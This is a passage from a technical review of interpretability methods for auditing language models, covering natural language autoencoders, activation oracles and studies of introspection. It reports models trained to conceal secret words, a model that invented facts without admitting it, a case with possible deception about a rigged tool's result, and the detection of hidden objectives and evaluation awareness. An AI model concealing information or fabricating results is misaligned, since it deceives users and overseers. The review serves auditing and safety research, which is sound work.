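The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read activations from a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth, often mentioned particular preferences but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so finding nothing at one layer is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

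### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can run them on the same text, subtract one activation from the other, and describe the difference. An NLA is never trained on such differences, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested whether it could handle arithmetic on activations. They combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the descriptions contained the fourth word of the analogy, in this case "queen". At the word's own position, the descriptions contained the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word.

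They then described differences for the models that conceal a secret word, using prompts unrelated to the secret. The descriptions contained the word most often at positions before the user's message, in the system prompt and the formatting tokens around it. Those tokens are the same for every prompt, so an auditor can read their descriptions without thinking of a good question or having the model generate anything.

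The NLA's descriptions also included "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for models with other secrets. An auditor who had only the "book" model would have mistaken this tendency for success in finding the secret.

Fine-tuning can also instil a broad tendency, which is harder to name than a word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on different kinds of harmful advice. An agent used the output of each tool to work out what the fine-tuning was for, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

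| Harmful training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The agent in the last column had no access to activations but could send up to five prompts to the two models.

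*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which applies the logit lens and Patchscopes to the activation difference at the first few tokens of random text. It can also add the difference back to the model to exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning. None of this requires training, so this is the audit tool that includes a frozen reader. Its high average doesn't measure how well the frozen reader works alone, because the agent also had output from the other two methods.

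A learned projection might improve that part. Pepper and colleagues trained some of their projections on contrastive vectors, and a difference between two models is a similar kind of vector. Someone would have to test whether those projections also work on differences between models.

The NLA's weakness here came partly from the style of its descriptions, which usually open with a genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent mistook this recurring label for the main finding. A recurring theme can therefore come from the NLA rather than the model being audited, and comparing descriptions from several models helps to reveal this.

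### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. A model that conceals "moon" represents a word that appears nowhere in its prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt. An auditor learns nothing new from a description that mentions this cause unless it also connects the cause to the behaviour.

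This may explain the earlier result that NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs didn't help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of changes to a prompt. To get clear answers, Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted a change as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved it by 15 or less. The agent could make five tool calls, and each NLA call could return descriptions for 32 positions.

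Varying these limits on Gemma-3-27B didn't help. Compared with the transcript alone, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools than Opus did.

In this test, anyone with access to the model could have tried the changed prompt. A complete investigation with 10 to 15 such experiments cost about $2, so changing the prompt is usually the better method when it is possible. NLAs matter more for questions that changing the prompt can't answer, but failure on the easier questions is a reason to be cautious about using NLAs for the harder ones.

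Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they tested whether descriptions show that a hint caused an error. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They counted an error as caused by the hint if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as an ordinary mistake if it gave the same wrong answer either way.

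A judge then had to sort the cases, 438 of each kind, using the NLA's description of the last square. The judge's score improved over the first 100 of the NLA's 500 training rounds but not after that, and none of the changes to the NLA's design clearly helped. An NLA can do better at reporting which options the squares mark, but that information is in the text itself.

Detecting invented facts seems more promising. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept those where Qwen reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. A judge looked for signs in the descriptions that the information was false, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge flagged only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without invented facts, so a positive result is worth investigating. But scores varied so much between training runs that they didn't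 use the test to compare NLAs, and a negative result from one NLA is weak evidence that the model invented nothing.

### Unspoken steps in mathematics

If descriptions revealed reasoning that a model doesn't write down, an auditor could monitor it. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B give only a number as its answer to each of 4,913 problems from the MATH benchmark. They sampled five descriptions of the activation just before each answer. A judge saw the problem, the model's answer and the correct answer, and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned a plausible method, such as using Vieta's formula for the roots of a polynomial.

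A reader that recovered only the general subject of a problem could name a plausible, standard method without detecting the one the model used. Wrong answers make a better test, because the reader often can't infer the particular mistake from the problem alone. Descriptions from the open-weight NLAs hint at a method before many correct answers to easy problems, but they seldom give a coherent series of steps and hardly ever identify a mistake that explains a wrong answer. These failures may not all come from the reader, since the models may do little reasoning that a description could report.

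More training doesn't always help. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, the MATH score rose for the first 100 rounds and then fell, even though the reconstruction reward kept improving. Recovery of secret words and injected concepts rose for most of the training. So the best checkpoint depends on what the auditor wants to find, and the reconstruction reward is a poor way to choose it.

### The cost of reading a transcript

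Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLAs for Claude generate about 500 tokens per activation, and they consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, which would cost $125 at $25 per million output tokens, the price Karvonen and colleagues quote for Opus. Reading 50 positions, as in the test for evaluation awareness, would cost about 60 cents. These costs are only illustrative, since nobody sells NLA output at that price.

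The released NLAs for open models write about 130 tokens per activation. A projection trained on short labels needs perhaps 10 to 20, so trying six injection scales takes roughly as many tokens as one description from an open NLA.

Choosing positions well saves more. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compares ways to choose them, using 4.7 million descriptions of transcripts that contain prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack the model) or concealment. A simple ranking based on the structure of the chat usually did better than signals computed from the model's attention, predictions or activations. On three of four datasets, reading only the top 5% of positions kept 95.8% of the success rate achieved by reading them all. The ranking was learned from labelled transcripts in which the threat occupied a fixed part of the conversation, so it may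 do worse where the threat could be anywhere.

### A workflow for an audit

The evidence supports using descriptions to develop a hypothesis and other methods to confirm it:

1. Choose positions and layers. The token that opens the assistant's turn is a good start, along with the system prompt for a fine-tuned model and the tokens around any suspicious behaviour. If readers for several layers exist, use more than one.
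2. Read for themes that recur across positions, not for single details. Run the same reader on a comparable model or transcript to find out which themes it produces anyway.
3. Write down a hypothesis and something it predicts, preferably something that would be surprising if the hypothesis were false.
4. Test the prediction without the reader. Depending on the hypothesis, this could mean changing the prompt, searching the training data or intervening on the model's activations.

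Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did roughly this in the rigged-tool case described earlier, where Opus 4.6 reported 491 instead of the tool's 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran, and they contributed more to the model's answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92 did.

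The graph confirms where the answer came from, but it does not confirm the descriptions' references to deception. Those references appeared only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive.

The fourth step is hardest for the most important claims. Šekrst and Geld note that auditors can check against hidden objectives only if researchers planted them, and that nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. An auditor who finds signs of either in a production model can still test whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. If no such test is possible, the audit report should list the claim as an unconfirmed hypothesis, along with the positions and layers it came from.

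## Whether the model is describing itself

When a model puts one of its own activations into words, researchers often call this self-interpretation. The term can refer to three different abilities.

The weakest claim about self-description is own-vector reading, in which the model describes a vector from its own earlier run after a researcher has copied the vector, projected it and placed it in a prompt. A stronger claim is privileged access, which means that a model reads its own activations more accurately than other models can. The strongest is introspection, in which a model reports a state while it is in that state, without being given a vector to describe.

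Own-vector reading happens whenever the subject and the reader are the same model. Privileged access and introspection need evidence.

### Why the same weights might help

The argument for privileged access has four steps:

1. The later layers of a model determine what an activation means, because its effect on the output depends on them.
2. A reader with the same weights has the same later layers, so the activation means the same thing to it.
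3. The soft token reaches those layers in a form they can use.
4. If a model can use a piece of information, it can also put it into words.

The first step is sound. The second holds exactly for a frozen reader and roughly for a tuned one. The third is doubtful, because a layer-19 activation doesn't normally enter the model at the embeddings. Untrained injection identified only 1% of the topics in Pepper and colleagues' tests, so sharing weights isn't enough without a projection. But a projection can also translate the activation for a different model.

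The fourth step is false as a general rule. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a lens that finds what an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. It replaces the remaining layers with an average of their effects:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell h_\ell$ by the unembedding gives a ranking of words. Most of a model's features lay outside the small set of representations that this lens picks up. With that set suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input but struggled with complex reasoning. A model can therefore use information that it can't report.

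Even if all four steps held, they would show only that the subject and the reader share a code. An exact copy of the model on another computer would read the activation just as well.

### Models from the same family

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested privileged access in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several readers to describe Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted SAE features at the embeddings and fine-tuned each reader to produce the features' existing labels. Two of the readers, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, also had a learned projection for each layer.

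The test used 1,550 held-out features, as well as ordinary activations and differences between activations, which were not in the training data. For features, a judge compared each description with the label. For the other vectors, a second model used the description to predict how strongly each token of a text would match the vector, and the score is the correlation with the real values. All scores are out of 100:

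| Reader | SAE features | Activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection fitted first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection started at random | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
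| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The subject did better than the much larger 70B model and Qwen, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, did equally well. With Gemma-2-9B as the subject, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on SAE features, compared with 43.5 for the subject itself. The advantage is therefore shared by models with similar activations and isn't specific to the model that produced the vector. Li, Guo and colleagues also found that readers generally did better the more their activations resembled the subject's.

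The scores on ordinary activations exaggerate the advantage. Qwen and the 70B model did worse than a lookup of the nearest training label, so their projections had evidently not learned to translate these activations. The 70B model was also limited when its projection started at random, because training could change the projection only through low-rank updates. Fitting the projection to matching activations beforehand nearly tripled the model's score.

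In two further tasks, readers predicted the effect of an intervention on Qwen3-8B. In one, the intervention replaced part of an activation with a vector from another prompt. A trained Qwen predicted the exact outcome in 64.0% of cases and a trained Llama in 54.1%. In the other, the intervention removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. The gap was larger on this task, with Qwen scoring 83.4% and Llama 58.1%.

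The hint task involves no activation. Qwen may have an advantage there because it can work out its own answer with and without the hint. That advantage would come from having the same weights, but it would show that a model can simulate its own behaviour, not that it can read its own vectors.

### A different model can read nearly as well

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) found a much smaller advantage for a model reading its own activations. On 1,500 questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.012 higher in ROUGE-L than Qwen3-4B when both read Llama's activations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022). Its BERTScore was 0.010 higher, with an interval that just reached zero. For Gemma-3-4B's activations, a different reader scored higher on each measure, and neither difference was significant.

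The gap between Llama and Qwen was most consistent on factual questions, where Llama had a BERTScore of 0.421 on its own activations and Qwen had 0.402. The two were almost level on comprehension and summaries. A projection may preserve the subject of a passage more easily than a name or date.

A larger reader model can also make up for not being the model that produced the activations. Qwen3-14B reached a BERTScore of 0.388 on Llama's activations, slightly above Llama's own 0.379. The paper doesn't report a confidence interval for this comparison, so it is best to treat the two scores as equal.

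### Why the results don't conflict

The two studies gave the other models very different chances to learn. UAV trained a large projection for a single layer, first on text recovery and then on questions, and tested it on the same kind of activations. Li, Guo and colleagues trained on SAE features from every layer and tested on both SAE features and ordinary activations.

Their results with less data support this explanation. With 1,024 features per layer, Llama reached 71% of its final score on SAE features and 89% on ordinary activations, while Qwen reached 35% and 46%. It seems that sharing weights lets a reader learn from less data, and that enough training on the right vectors can largely make up for not sharing them.

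The tasks also differ. Any competent language model represents the subject of a news story, so a projection may be able to map one model's representation to a similar one in the model reading it. But an SAE feature may be specific to one model. Qwen was still about six points behind on SAE features even when trained on all the data, so some of the advantage may remain.

A fair test would train two models, $A$ and $B$, to read both themselves and each other, with the same amount of data for the projections. If $s(r, t)$ is the score of reader $r$ on subject $t$, the advantage from reading oneself is

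$$\frac{s(A,A) + s(B,B) - s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}$$

This removes differences in how well each model reads and how easy each is to read. Suppose $A$ scores 70 on itself and 60 on $B$, while $B$ scores 80 on itself and 75 on $A$. $B$ reads $A$ better than $A$ reads itself, but the advantage is still 7.5 points. Qwen3-14B's result therefore doesn't rule out privileged access for Llama.

### Reporting a state from within it

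Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested introspection in Claude models by injecting vectors that represent concepts. These were contrastive vectors much like Pepper and colleagues' topic vectors, but Lindsey added them to the residual stream while the model processed an ordinary prompt and wrote its reply. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

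A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions didn't make it answer "yes" more often, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

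Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness, which help to show what a soft token leaves untested:

| Criterion | Projected soft token | Concept injection |
|---|---|---|
| The report is accurate | Often, for broad topics | In about a fifth of trials for Opus 4.1 |
| The report depends on the state | Yes, if another activation changes the description | Yes, since reports appear only with an injection |
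| The model doesn't infer the state from its own output | Yes, but the prompt supplies the vector | Yes, when the report comes before the concept appears in the reply |
| The model represents the fact that it is in the state | Untested | Indirect evidence only |

With a soft token, the prompt already indicates that there is something to describe and where it is, so the model doesn't have to detect anything or distinguish its own state from its input. The model is also no longer in the state that the vector came from.

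*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting an injection from identifying its content. Identification can be a simple readout, because adding a "bread" direction makes "bread" a likely word. To measure identification separately, the researchers prefilled the reply with a statement that there was an injected thought, leaving the model to name it. A soft-token prompt that begins the reply with *The meaning of "[placeholder]" is* does nearly the same thing.

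Detection is more complicated. In Gemma-3-27B, features just after the injection point responded to the disturbance and suppressed later features that normally produced the answer "No". The pretrained model lacked this circuit and reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Adding a single trained bias vector to the finished chat model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points. So, as with a projection's bias, a constant shift drew out an ability the model already had.

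### What the models may be detecting

Models can often detect that something is unusual without identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. Qwen reported up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named the concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If detecting an injection gave the model access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

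Some of the reports may also reflect a bias towards answering "yes" under injection. With injection at one layer and strength, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a genuine signal remained at the layers they focused on.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. Even when they could also choose "manipulation of the prompt", they could not reliably tell the two apart. This suggests that the models detect irregularities in general. It doesn't rule out introspection, since a model could represent its state correctly without knowing what caused it.

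Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model that classifies the sentiment of a text uses its own hidden states, but nobody would call this introspection. Similarly, a correct description of a projected soft token shows that the model can process the vector, but not that it represents the vector as one of its own states.

### Training small models to introspect

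*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that yes-or-no questions about injected thoughts don't work for small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, injection raised the score for "Yes" by the same amount whether the model was asked about an injected thought or asked if humans can breathe underwater.

They therefore injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, so that a bias towards "yes" couldn't help. Fine-tuning on this task raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%, averaged over layers and strengths. Accuracy also rose from 30.2% to as much as 52.2% on a task that was not in the training data, choosing the sentence with the stronger injection. Chance on that task is 50%, so this is only weak evidence that the ability carries over to other tasks.

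This method is more like an activation oracle than Lindsey's experiment. Both train a model to use a vector added at an earlier position, and the model could find the right sentence by attending to the most unusual activations. But the training shows that small models can learn to report where something happened inside them, which a soft-token prompt doesn't require.

Injection is also artificial. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as a later word in their reply, without altering their activations or letting them write out any reasoning. Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could (p = 0.021), though they may have been simulating their own answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites a less favourable result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature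 no better than that of other models.

### Whether a model can explain a soft prompt

Learned soft prompts are a useful test of the claim that a model can describe whatever it can use. A soft prompt controls the model's behaviour, and researchers know what behaviour they trained the prompt to produce.

*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) describes an ordinary soft prompt that made a model answer in Spanish. When asked what the prompt meant, the model couldn't describe it, and the soft prompt activated few or no SAE features. After the soft prompt was trained inside the phrase "Please §.", where § stands for the soft prompt, the model answered "Please respond in Spanish." The earlier experiment with conciseness had the same outcome.

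So a model won't necessarily describe a vector correctly just because the vector strongly affects that same model's behaviour. The vector also has to resemble something the model treats as language. A soft prompt gains this resemblance from being trained inside a phrase, while an activation has to gain it from the projection.

A simpler explanation would be that the model just names the vocabulary word closest to the soft token. The conciseness experiment counts against this, because the model's wrong answer, "Rewrite", wasn't one of the nearest vocabulary entries. But if a soft token is very close to a word's embedding, describing it correctly may only require knowing that word. Anyone using a projection can check for this by comparing the soft token with every row of the embedding table.

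Complex behaviour is harder to describe. The same researchers trained a soft prompt to imitate a model they had steered towards theatrical role-play. The model's descriptions included the styles of William S. Burroughs and J. G. Ballard, as well as invented characters. Some were partly right, but none captured the whole behaviour.

One way to test a description is to use it as an ordinary instruction. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) does this with soft prompts that help a vision-language model detect objects. With the soft prompt in place, the model described the objects in the training images, then condensed its descriptions into a written instruction. Used without the soft prompt, this instruction worked as well as one from a dedicated search method. But the model had also been given the images, so this result alone doesn't show that its descriptions drew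 on the soft prompt. The paper's control, which repeats the procedure without the soft prompt, tests this more directly.

### What "its own internal state" can mean

We can say "the model describes its own internal state" if "its own" means only that the projected activation came from the same model. The description must also depend on the activation, and the model's existing knowledge must not be enough to explain it. "The model describes an activation from an earlier run" is more accurate, because the model is not reporting what is happening as it writes.

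If "describing itself" implies that a model has better access to its own activations than an outsider does, the evidence supports this only in part. A model has an advantage over unrelated models, especially when training data is scarce, but closely related models can share that advantage, and a well-trained projection can remove most of it. A user should therefore choose a reader by its accuracy on held-out activations, even if that means using a different model.

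If "describing itself" implies introspection, soft tokens provide no direct evidence that the model is doing it. Concept injection shows that some models can report a disturbance in their activations, though unreliably, and it is unclear whether they represent the disturbance as a state of their own.

A projection can also be useful because it does something other than introspection. Introspective reports can contain only what a model is able to report, while a trained map may put other information into a form the model can describe. This may be why Qwen3-8B was better at identifying when a book was written with the NLA descriptions than from the text alone.
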